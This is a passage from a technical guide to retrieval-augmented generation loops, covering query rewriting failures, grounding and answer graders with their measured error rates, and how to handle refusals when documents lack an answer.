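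The set-up may have put searching again at a disadvantage. The prompt instructed the agent not to repeat actions unnecessarily and to answer once it saw relevant documents. The score also covered only the last search, so the agent got no credit for good passages that only the first search found. A loop that keeps passages from every round would lose fewer of them. Even so, the reranker scored 2.5 points higher than a single search without any new query.

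On average, the agent also used 3.3 times as many input tokens, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. Since it rarely searched twice, most of the extra input must have come from its ordinary steps. It reads its instructions to decide on a search, reads the passages to decide whether they are good enough, and passes them to another prompt for writing the answer. In the fixed pipeline, rewriting took nearly half of the time and reranking at most 2%, so for finance and grammar questions like these, it is better to add a reranker first.

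To compare final answers on the finance questions, Ferrazzi and colleagues used the fixed pipeline with both rewriting and reranking, and had another model judge the results. With the smallest of four Qwen3 models as the generator, the judge rated 58.4% of the agent's answers acceptable, against 51.4% of the fixed pipeline's. With the three larger models, the fixed pipeline scored 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points higher than the agent.

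An agent that decides when to search may skip searches it needs. In a separate test, the agent nearly always recognized which finance and grammar questions called for a search, but it searched for only 49.3% of the claims it was supposed to check. The paper's figures imply a precision of about 94%, so the agent seldom searched needlessly and often failed to search when it should have, although the paper attributes the result to unnecessary searches.

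### When the query drifts from the question

A rewrite can lose a condition the user cared about. *Fishing for Answers* (2025) describes someone who left a company three years ago and asks whether they can still recover their housing fund contributions. The model rewrote this as "housing fund withdrawal time limit regulations" and then as "housing fund withdrawal conditions for resigned employees". The last query could return a good page on resignations that does not mention a time limit.

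*Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) found a similar case in the records of Search-R1. The user typed "chris cornell she's going to change the world", looking for the song with that lyric. The second query left out Chris Cornell, the third search returned documents about a song called "Changed the World", and the final answer was wrong.

In the logs, drift shows up as a name, date or condition that is in the question but missing from the query. This is a warning sign if the system dropped the term before finding anything to replace it. Sometimes the term is no longer needed, as when a follow-up search on Douglass's marriage leaves out the newspaper's name.

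The main remedy is to keep the original question and write every new query from it. The LangGraph tutorial instead writes each new query from the previous rewrite. The system can also search with the user's wording alongside the first rewrite. In *Fishing for Answers*, this raised performance by 3.5 points on the two easiest question levels, where the user's wording was often already good.

Running more queries can also bring in irrelevant passages. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) points out that reciprocal rank fusion, a common way of merging result lists, weights all queries equally, so one that has drifted from the original question counts as much as a good one. Reranking the merged passages against that question and any facts already found should remove many of the irrelevant ones.

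### When the new query repeats the old one

Rewriting a query can change little, as an example from Ferrazzi and colleagues' study shows. The user had asked about the difference between "these" and "those". The agent first searched for "difference between these and those in English grammar", then for "correct usage and difference between these and those in English grammar". The second search returned the most useful post from the first.

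Large logs show the same tendency. *ITER* (2026), a paper unrelated to ITER-RETGEN, analysed 26,482 runs of a search agent. On average, 7.6 out of ten documents returned by the second search were new to the agent, compared with 6.6 for the third search and 3.9 for searches from the eighth onward. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning and Martins, 2026) studied 14.4 million search requests and found that repetition was high in fact-seeking sessions and increased as the sessions went on. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), agents often resubmit earlier queries, possibly as a default when their other strategies fail.

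Comparing the text of queries catches exact repeats but not the "these" and "those" pair. A better measure is the share of returned passages that the system has already seen, which a program can calculate from passage identifiers. If that share is high, the rewriter's prompt should include what has already failed. *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (Ran, Alaofi and colleagues, 2026) describes an award-winning system that does this with a 4B model. The system keeps a list of past queries and summaries of the useful documents, then prompts the model for a new query that targets the remaining gap and avoids queries that failed. The paper does not test the list separately, but the list adds only a few tokens per round.

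### When a wrong draft steers the search

Jesse Hogan's height was the last fact in its chain, so getting it wrong didn't affect the next search. An error earlier in the chain is much worse. If the draft lists Martin Delany as the publisher of *The North Star*, which he actually co-edited with Douglass, the next search will be about Delany's marriage, and every passage it returns may be accurate but no help in answering the question.

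Shao and colleagues examined 20 questions that ITER-RETGEN got wrong after two rounds on HotpotQA. Thirteen failures involved retrieval, and in ten of those a completely wrong first draft had misdirected the second search. The sample is small and the model dates from 2022, but any method that searches with unverified text has this weakness.

One sign in the logs is a new name in the query that appears neither in the question nor in any passage so far. Ning and Martins propose a similar measure, which checks whether new query terms occur in earlier results, and they found that these terms often do. A name from the model's memory isn't necessarily wrong, but the system should confirm it before relying on it. However, this check would miss Delany if a passage mentions him as co-editor of the paper. Catching that error requires a grounding check on the intermediate claim "Delany published *The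 North Star*".

The safest change is to build queries only from facts that a passage supports, as FAIR-RAG is designed to do. A system that must use a draft can remove the doubtful words or turn them into a question, as FLARE does. Keeping the original question in the query, as ITER-RETGEN does, gives the retriever something correct to match, though this was not enough in those ten cases.

### When the collection does not have the answer

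Some searches fail however good the query is. In Aghajani Asl and colleagues' analysis, retrieval failures were the largest group of errors, at 32.5%, and their main cause was that the collection did not contain the information. On TriviaQA, which asks about obscure facts, retrieval failures made up 47% of errors.

When the collection lacks the needed fact, the logs show new queries and new passages each round, unlike those of a repeating query, but the same gap remains. A poor retriever can produce the same pattern, so it is worth trying a keyword search for the exact name or title before concluding that the fact is missing. If that search finds nothing, the loop should switch to another source. CRAG turns to the web, which makes sense for a public fact such as someone's occupation. For a company's leave policy, another internal collection is probably better, because a web search would return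 other companies' policies, and a relevance grader might well accept one. If no other source is suitable, the loop should abstain and tell the user which fact it could not find.

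## Checking the answer against the passages

A grounding grader checks whether the passages support everything in an answer. Much of the research calls an unsupported claim a hallucination, whether a passage contradicts it or it is baseless, meaning that no passage mentions it. Self-RAG built this check into the generator as its support token, but a separate grader can check the answers of any system.

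The methods are easiest to compare on one example, adapted from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*. A search returns four sentences about a subscription:

1. The promotional extension applies to the free-trial plan, not to paid plans.
2. Only new users can get it, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may ask for one extension of seven days.

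The user asks about the rules for the free trial, and the model writes: "The free trial lasts 14 days. Verified new users can extend it once, by seven days. It includes priority email support." The retrieved text supports the first two claims but contains nothing about email support.

### Five kinds of grader

Embedding similarity is the simplest method. An encoder turns the answer and each passage into embeddings, and the grader accepts the answer if the closest passage is close enough.

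An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check an answer, the grader pairs each sentence with each passage and keeps the sentence's highest probability of support. MiniCheck, a family of small fact-checking models, grew out of this approach. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), its 7B version was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 synthetic ones.

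A prompted judge reads the passages, the question and the whole answer, and returns one verdict. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to think step by step and to count a claim as supported if the source states or directly implies it.

A trained span detector labels every token of the answer to mark the exact words that lack support. *LettuceDetect* (2025) trained its detector on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported words. In one RAGTruth example, the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%", the answer has "highest 75%", and the annotators marked only those two words. A marked span shows where the problem is in the answer, but not which passage the span conflicts with.

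Claim-level checking splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the passages, usually with a prompted judge or an entailment model.

### One answer, claim by claim

RT4CHART, the system that Yu, Zhang and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that make sense alone. "It includes priority email support" becomes "The free trial includes priority email support." The model does not see the passages yet, so they cannot influence how it words the claims.
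2. A judge compares each claim with small overlapping chunks of the retrieved text. One contradiction outweighs any support, and one supporting chunk outweighs any number of chunks that do not mention the claim.
3. The judge compares each claim with the full text and can overturn the first result.
4. The answer passes only if every claim does.

With chunks of two sentences, the example gives these verdicts:

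| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The free trial lasts 14 days | not mentioned | supported | supported | supported |
| Verified new users can extend the free trial once, by seven days | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | supported |
| The free trial includes priority email support | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

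The second claim fails in every chunk because no chunk contains both sentence 2, which specifies who can get an extension, and sentence 4, which specifies its length. It passes once the judge reads both sentences. The third claim still has no support, so the answer fails.

A single verdict on the whole answer would hide this detail. A "no" doesn't identify which sentence to repair, and the judge might return "yes" because most of the answer is accurate. Averaging scores has the same weakness. If the three claims get support scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though the lowest score is far below it.

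Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measured this effect with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On RAGTruth, AUC was 0.736 when the detector scored each answer by its average and 0.814 when it used the worst sentence. On a set of meeting summaries, the same change raised AUC from 0.608 to 0.697. On a set of short factual answers, the difference was not significant.

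Yu, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini mark the unsupported text directly, in one prompt. It caught 63% of the bad answers, compared with 72% for the full system running on the same model, and precision was similar. The direct prompt was much worse at locating the errors. The overlap between its marked text and the human marks had an F1 of 0.08, compared with 0.40 for the full system. If the loop will repair the answer, locating errors more accurately is probably a better reason to check claims separately than catching more bad answers.

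Extra checks take more calls and create more chances to reject a good answer. If each judgement takes a separate call, the example needs 15 calls: three to split the sentences, nine for the chunks and three for the full text. False rejections accumulate over claims, just as false acceptances do over passages. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a good answer with ten claims fails about 40% of the time.

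### Error rates on recent benchmarks

RAGTruth is the most common test set for this task. It contains 17,790 responses from six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to 2,965 prompts for summaries, business descriptions and answers to questions (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025). *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the question-answering responses contain at least one unsupported span.

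Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as a judge on RAGTruth's questions and on TRIVIA+, their own set of 3,224 answers, some with much longer contexts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares several judges with 320 human ratings of long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The published scores imply these error rates:

| Judge | Test set | Share of answers ungrounded | Ungrounded answers accepted | Grounded answers rejected |
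|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RAGTruth questions | 18% | 14% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TRIVIA+ | 35% | 18% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | FACTS Grounding | 21% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | FACTS Grounding | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | FACTS Grounding | 21% | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | FACTS Grounding | 21% | 51% | 17% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate judge in the FACTS comparison, at 80.9%, but it detected only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Accepting every answer would have been 78.8% accurate. GPT-5 with the new prompt was only 71.6% accurate but detected 46 of the 68.

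A slight change to the prompt raised GPT-5's catches from 19 to 46, but it also raised false rejections from 18 to 69 out of 252 grounded answers. A developer who edits a grading prompt therefore needs to measure both error rates again.

FACTS Grounding averages the scores of two judges because models tend to favour their own answers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which covers the first version of the benchmark, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average.

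Several recent judges reject too much rather than too little. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the stronger GLM-4.7, their system caught 99% of the ungrounded answers in a relabelled version of RAGTruth, but about a third of its rejections were wrong. *LEMON* (2026), which used a 32B model to mark unsupported spans, also found that over-flagging was the main error and clear misses were rare in the sample checked. The pattern is not universal, since GPT-5 had 22 misses on FACTS Grounding.

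Small trained checkers need much less computation than a prompted judge and sometimes perform nearly as well. Bouke compared several methods on the same RAGTruth sentences, with about 13% of those in the test portion unsupported. MiniCheck reached an AUC of 0.831 and a 14B judge reached 0.853, but the judge needed about 28 times as much computation. The gap was wider on meeting summaries, where 19% of sentences were unsupported. MiniCheck reached 0.788 there and the judge 0.881.

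Seo and colleagues combined LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets, with three others. About 44% of the claims in their final set were unsupported. They scored each grader by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1 got 88.7 with nine worked examples in its prompt, and MiniCheck got 81.2.

Worked examples helped 12 of the 13 models Seo and colleagues tried, but Chen and colleagues added three examples to their judge's prompt and saw almost no change. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) shows the judge several human-labelled answers for the same source. That is practical for a benchmark, but a live loop rarely has labelled answers for the passages it has just retrieved.

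### What embedding similarity cannot detect

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) built a detector from embedding similarity, entailment and word-level similarity. Sinha set its threshold to catch 95% of the bad answers in each dataset, then counted how many good ones it rejected.

When the errors were artificial, made by swapping in answers to other questions, the detector rejected no good answers. It rejected 88% of the good answers among 300 from RAGTruth, and every good answer in HaluEval, another test set. An OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, did no better on HaluEval.

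This happens because a wrong answer can be very close in meaning to its source. "The free trial lasts 40 days" has the same subject and nearly the same words as "The free trial lasts 14 days." Training an encoder to place texts on the same topic together does little to separate these two sentences. An answer on a different topic is easy to detect, which is why the results on artificial errors were so good.

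Sinha also tried GPT-4o mini as a judge on HaluEval. It rejected 7% of the good answers and caught 67% of the bad ones, so its rejection rate can't be fairly compared with that of a detector set to catch 95%. The judge still did far better than embeddings, which Sinha estimated would reject about 78% of the good answers even at a 67% catch rate.

The paper describes HaluEval's errors as real, but Chen and colleagues point out that a model wrote them when prompted for wrong answers. They trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on RAGTruth, where the errors arose naturally. So HaluEval's good and bad answers do differ, but a similarity threshold doesn't detect the difference. The poor result on RAGTruth is the better evidence against embeddings. Embeddings can flag an answer that is completely off topic, but they are a poor basis for accepting an answer.

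Entailment is more useful than Sinha's results alone suggest. Bouke's entailment baseline, which scored individual sentences, had an AUC of 0.721 on RAGTruth, well above guessing. However, a threshold strict enough to catch nearly every error would still reject many good sentences.

### Why the threshold has to be set again

Sinha's detector needed a threshold of 0.474 on the artificial errors and 0.060 on HaluEval to catch the same share of bad answers. A developer who tuned the threshold on the artificial errors and then used it on HaluEval would have missed most of the errors there.

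Two graders with the same overall score can also make opposite mistakes. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo and a 7B version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy on one of the LLM-AggreFact datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's success rates on supported and unsupported claims. GPT-4 Turbo recognized 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. In a loop, MiniCheck would trigger many more unnecessary repairs but let fewer errors through.

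When fewer answers are ungrounded, a smaller share of the grader's rejections are right, even if its error rates stay the same. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded answers to RAGTruth's questions, 18% of which were ungrounded, about 48% of its rejections were right. With the same error rates, only 18% of its rejections would be right in a system where 5% of answers are ungrounded.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the low-cost grading model Jev on 44 benchmarks for various failures, including unsupported claims. Jev ranked cases well without tuning, with a median AUC of 0.886. Its probabilities were less reliable for estimating how common each failure was, with a median error of 12.5 percentage points.

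Choosing a threshold from ten labelled cases raised Jev's median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, but most of that gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On benchmarks with validated labels, the chosen threshold gave a slightly lower score than the default of 0.5, so ten cases may be too few to rely on.

The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Godbole and Jia tuned a grader on one model's RAGTruth answers and used it to estimate how often five other models made unsupported claims. For answers to web questions, tuning to match the overall error rate reduced the average estimation error from 14.4 to 3.4 points, while tuning for balanced accuracy increased it to 20.2. Neither goal is quite right for a loop, which has to weigh the harm of each missed error against that of each unnecessary repair. It makes sense to label a sample of the system's own answers, including enough ungrounded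 ones to measure both error rates, and to repeat this after changing the generator or the grading prompt.

### Where graders go wrong

A grounding grader should accept an answer that faithfully repeats an incorrect source. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to mark such claims as supported even when the claims contradict well-known facts. The outdated leave policy passed for the same reason.

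A grader may make the opposite mistake with claims that combine several facts, rejecting them even though they are right. "With the extension, the trial lasts up to 21 days" is correct, but the number 21 appears nowhere in the text, so the reader has to add 14 and 7. Small checkers are weak at this kind of reasoning. On a set of claims about tables and other complex material, Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 59.3 for MiniCheck and 75.1 for o1. On multi-hop claims, the scores were 74.9 and 85.3. Adding synthetic multi-hop examples to the training of another small model raised its score from 58.5 to 66.0 on the first set and from 75.6 to 81.0 on the second.

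Splitting the text into chunks makes such claims harder to verify. Godbole and Jia ran the same grader on whole documents and on 500-token chunks. When no chunk contained all the wording that a claim shared with the document, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Fewer than 5% changed in the other direction. The grader should read the passages together when they fit in its context.

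A dropped caveat is hard to notice because the rest of the sentence is often copied from the source. "Users can extend the free trial by seven days" repeats most of the policy but omits the requirement that they be new and verified. Godbole and Jia found that graders caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers when those claims shared most of their wording with the source.

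Claim splitting can also drop a qualifier. If the splitter shortens "Verified new users can extend the trial" to "Users can extend the trial", the judge evaluates a claim that the answer did not make. RT4CHART's splitter is supposed to keep qualifiers such as negations, quantities, dates and words like "may".

Graders also accept a citation that the model added after answering from memory, provided the cited text agrees with the answer. Bouke's detector offers a partial test. It compares the probability that a language model gives each sentence with the passages in the prompt and without them:

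gap(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ [ log p(y_t | c, y_<t) − log p(y_t | y_<t) ]

Here y is the sentence, |y| its number of tokens, y_t its t-th token, y_<t the text before that token, and c the passages. A small gap suggests that the sentence does not depend on the passages. The method needs no training and had an AUC of 0.745 on RAGTruth, but only 0.603 on short factual answers. The scoring model could often produce those answers from memory, so the gap could be small even when the passages supported them. The scoring model also differs from the generator, so the gap cannot show how the generator produced the sentence.

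An answer with a wrong citation number can also pass. Chen and colleagues' annotators ignored citation numbers, and a grader that reads all the passages will accept a claim supported by passage 2 even if the answer cites passage 4. To check the citations, the grader should see each claim with only the passages cited for it.

Long contexts seem to make grading harder, but part of the measured drop in F1 comes from a change in the mix of answers. On TRIVIA+, the F1 of Chen and colleagues' prompted judge fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000. The share of ungrounded answers also fell, from 40% to 28%, which lowers F1 by itself. If the judge's overall error rates had stayed constant, its F1 would still have dropped by almost the same amount, from about 0.73 to 0.64. The F1 of their trained classifier fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50, so the longer contexts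 probably hurt it.

The human labels contain errors too. Annotators relabelled 408 RAGTruth answers to make RAGTruth++, and the number of unsupported spans rose from 86 to 865. On the new labels, LettuceDetect had a precision of 0.92 but caught only 23% of the bad answers. It was trained on the original labels, so it may have learned to ignore many of the errors that the first annotators missed. RT4CHART caught 72% of the bad answers, with a precision of 0.85.

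Seo and colleagues found that at least 6.7% of 1,749 benchmark cases had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these cases, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. They inspected only the 344 cases where a model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that seemed sound, so they would have missed any errors the models shared with the annotators.

Scoring a grader against a model's labels instead of human labels can make it look much better than it is. Chen and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt included worked examples. Its F1 was 0.93 against labels that a language model had produced using the same basic prompt without the examples, but only 0.69 against human labels. Human labelling is also difficult. Individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after training, so Chen and colleagues collected several votes on each sentence.

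### Repairing a rejected answer

These benchmarks measure only detection, so they cannot show which repair works best. The grader's reason for rejecting a claim is still a useful guide for choosing a repair.

A contradicted claim is usually the easiest to rewrite because the right information is already in the passages. If the answer includes the claim that users need no verification, the grader can return that claim with sentence 2, and the model can correct it. The repair prompt should also include the question and the rest of the answer so the correction fits.

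If the passages neither support nor contradict a claim, the model can't use them to correct it. The loop can search for the missing fact with a query such as "free trial priority email support", which makes sense if the user asked about support. If the claim was an unnecessary addition, deleting it takes less work than another search.

Deletion can leave an answer that is grounded but useless. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told only that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The document fully supports this response, but it tells the user almost nothing. Deleting a sentence can also remove a caveat that another sentence needs, or leave "it" referring to the wrong thing. The loop should delete a claim only if the remaining text still answers the question, and then check the whole answer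 again.

If the unsupported claim is the answer itself and a search finds no support, the system should abstain on that point. It can still give the parts that passed, which is more useful than refusing to answer the whole question. For example, it could say, "The free trial lasts 14 days. The policy does not mention email support."

Graders often reject good claims, so a rejection is worth confirming before deleting anything. Guo and colleagues found that Jev's median accuracy rose from 79% to 93% when they kept only the more confident half of its decisions. The less confident ones could go to a stronger judge or a person. Bouke warns that using a detector to filter answers silently can suppress correct statements and lead users to stop checking. Bouke recommends showing users the flagged sentence and the reason instead.

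## Checking that the answer responds to the question, and allowing a refusal

An answer can be fully grounded and still be no use to the person who asked, so the last check in the loop compares the answer with the question. The usual version of this check rejects an honest "the documents do not say", and the loop continues until it produces something that looks like an answer.

### What the grader can judge

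A grader needs only the question and the answer in its prompt to judge whether the answer responds to the question, covers all its parts and has the right form. "The trial is generous" fails as a reply to "How long is the free trial?" Ordinary code can check some format requirements, such as a length limit.

Without the source, the grader cannot judge whether an answer is true. "The free trial lasts 40 days" responds to the question just as well as "14 days" does. The grader can judge completeness only partly. If the user asks who can extend the trial, "new users" looks complete unless you've read the policy and know that those users must also verify their identity. The prompt in *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) therefore includes the source. The judge extracts the claims needed to answer the question, looks for each one in the answer, and returns INCORRECT,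 PARTIAL or COMPLETE.

### One question, three formats

Suppose the user asks, "How long is the free trial, and does it include email support?" The policy gives the length as 14 days and does not mention email support. These are the verdicts that each type of prompt would plausibly produce:

| Answer | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | Checklist: length | Checklist: support |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| "It lasts 14 days." | could be either | 3 | answered | missing |
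| "It lasts 14 days. The policy does not mention email support." | no | 3 | answered | declined |
| "It lasts 14 days and includes email support." | yes | 5 | answered | answered |

The score of 3 doesn't show which half needs work, and it is the same whether the answer overlooks a part of the question or admits that it can't answer that part. With the checklist, the loop can ask the generator for the missing part in the first case and search for passages on email support in the second. The invented answer in the last row passes under all three formats, and only the grounding check can catch it.

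Ratings on a scale can also be unreliable when there is no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top. The ratings from Self-RAG's usefulness token, which also runs from 1 to 5, bunch near the top too.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared a yes-or-no judge, a five-point judge and a form with five fixed fields, which a program converts into a score. They measured balanced error, the average of a grader's error on correct answers and its error on incorrect ones. It was 0.112 for the yes-or-no judge, 0.116 for the five-point judge and 0.077 for the form. The five-point scale evidently brought no improvement over yes or no on this measure. The form's lower error is harder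 to attribute to its format, because all the graders had reference answers but only the form also had facts retrieved for the question. With a different judge model, the form's balanced error was no longer lower.

### Judging without a reference answer

A live loop has no reference answer, which greatly limits how far its verdicts on correctness can be trusted. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,200 model responses to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. Without a correct reference, model judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts (κ) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer. The models date from 2024, and current ones can answer more of these questions, but no model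 learns a firm's private documents in training.

Judges without a reference answer seem to err mostly by accepting wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human ratings. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges came from accepting a wrong answer.

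By contrast, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded answers to legal questions and was given the official answers, was mostly wrong by being too strict. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%.

Passages can give a judge much of the benefit of a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 0.852 with the source knowledge, 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.645 with neither. This is a good reason to add the passages to the answer grader's prompt. Having the judge answer the question first is riskier. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improved verdicts when the judge's own answer was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

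Style also affects the verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour longer answers, well-formatted answers and answers that don't express uncertainty. A refusal is usually short and admits uncertainty, so it is at a disadvantage apart from any effect of the grader's instructions.

### How a loop turns a refusal into a wrong answer

Those instructions often make the problem worse. Mistral AI instructs its generator to say that it doesn't know when it doesn't know. Its answer grader then requires that the answer "helps to answer" the question, so "I don't know" fails even though it follows the generator's instructions. The grader in the LangGraph tutorial judges whether an answer "addresses / resolves" the question, which treats the two verbs as equivalent, although an honest refusal addresses a question without resolving it.

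Suppose that someone asks Mistral AI's loop only whether the free trial includes email support:

1. The model writes, "The policy does not say." The grounding grader accepts this, because the policy indeed does not say.
2. The answer grader rejects it, and the loop runs a web search.
3. The search finds another company's free trial, which does include email support. The loop adds that page to the passages.
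4. The model writes, "Yes, the free trial includes email support." The grounding grader finds support in the new page, the answer grader sees a clear reply, and the loop ends.

The first answer, a refusal, was right, and the loop replaced it. If the web search finds nothing, the model may refuse again, and the loop will repeat the search with the same question because this code never rewrites it. After the third refusal, the retry counter stops the run, and the user gets the same answer the model gave before the two useless searches. The LangGraph tutorial has no counter, so the refusals could continue until the run reaches the recursion limit.

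Including the rejection in the next prompt is a sensible way to repair unsupported claims, but it could add to the pressure to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) deliberately applies such pressure with a follow-up prompt that tells a model that chose "Unknown" to pay more attention and select one of the other options. That may be reasonable for a multiple-choice test with a known answer, but in a retrieval loop an answer may not exist.

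### A verdict for "properly declined"

The fix is to give the answer grader a third verdict, "properly declined", and to check that verdict against the passages. The loop first has to recognize a refusal, which is easiest if the generator marks it. One policy in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) has the model set a decision field to "abstain" and leave the answer empty. The prompt in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) specifies a fixed sentence stating that the documents lack some of the required information. A program can detect either marker without another model call.

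Detecting refusals that have no fixed wording requires a classifier. The classifier prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers stock phrases such as "I don't know" and other expressions of ignorance or high uncertainty.

A refusal is correct only if the passages lack the answer. DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes a judge that accepted "insufficient information" as the reply to a question about someone's cousin, although the reference answer listed names. The grader that checks whether the passages contain enough information should therefore see the question and the passages but not the refusal, because the refusal's reasoning might bias its grade. Feng and colleagues similarly retrieve evidence using only the question.

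The loop's logic for a refusal then becomes:

```
if the answer declines:
    if the passages are sufficient:
        write the answer again, given the passage that settles it
    else if another search is allowed:
        search for the missing fact
    else:
        return the refusal and name the missing fact
```

The final branch counts as a success. With a checklist, the same logic applies to each part of the question, so the free-trial answer can be marked "answered" for the trial's length and "properly declined" for email support.

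Some replies decline and then answer anyway, such as "The policy does not mention email support, but most free trials include it." *MARO* (2026) puts these hedges in a separate category. A loop should treat the second half as a claim and send it to the grounding grader, which would reject it.

The grader should use "properly declined" only when the answer rightly declines the question, not when the grader is unsure. Feng and colleagues found that decisions about whether a response answers at all were far more stable between runs than "cannot judge" verdicts. Of the answers that received "cannot judge", 79–89% were correct.

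Checking a refusal is also an unsolved task. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, had judge models pick the better response in each of 2,000 pairs. The criteria put the validity of a refusal ahead of grounding, completeness and conciseness, so a judge should prefer the substantive response unless the question is unanswerable, when it should prefer the refusal. OpenAI's o1, the best of 20 models, chose correctly and consistently on only 55.3% of the pairs, though that figure covers all four criteria.

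A method that needs less computation is to decline whenever the best passage's similarity score falls below a threshold, as in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026). This catches questions on subjects outside the collection, but it would miss the question about email support, because the trial policy is close in topic and would score well.

### What three products did when the documents had no answer

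Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured how three commercial RAG products behave when the collection lacks the answer. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products. They released their logs, and their product did not get the best overall score.

They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same documents into every product. In 18 cases the document did not contain the answer. The team had not planned these gaps but kept them as a test. They asked each product every question three times, so each product had 54 trials on these 18 questions. They counted any answer to these questions as a violation, even a true one, because nothing in the collection could support it.

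The overall score was the share of right answers minus k times the share of wrong ones. Refusals scored 0, and violations counted as wrong answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − k(1 − p), which is higher than the 0 for refusing only when p is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 50% at k = 1 and 90% at k = 9.

| Product | Declined | Right, all questions | Gap questions answered | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 9 |
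|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 94.8% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 0.2% | 96.8% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.645 |

When the products did answer, they were almost equally accurate, at 97.0% to 98.0%. Their violation rates differed far more. The paper's range of "0–98%" overstates the spread, though, because the lowest measured rate was 16.7%. There were only 18 gap questions, so the difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai could easily be chance, but Gemini clearly differs from both.

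Many of the violations were correct answers that the models gave from memory. By the published counts, Gemini gave 20 wrong answers in its 54 trials, OpenAI gave 6 and CustomGPT.ai gave 3. For private documents, where a model has no correct memory to use, Do Rosario and colleagues expect more fabrication, but they did not test this.

The study attributes the differences to each product's policy on when to answer, but the products also differed in their models and search systems, so it can't isolate the effect of policy. Prompt instructions on how to decline do not explain the pattern, because OpenAI and Gemini both received them, while CustomGPT.ai declined most often without them.

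CustomGPT.ai's cautious product declined to answer 289 times when the collection contained the answer, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. A loop should run another search before accepting refusals like these. In pilot runs, about a third of the product's failures occurred even though the retrieved text contained the right answer. In those cases, generating a new answer from the same passages would be better than searching again.

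In an early run, the team's refusal classifier was failing silently, and the fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer, the same mistake the answer grader makes.

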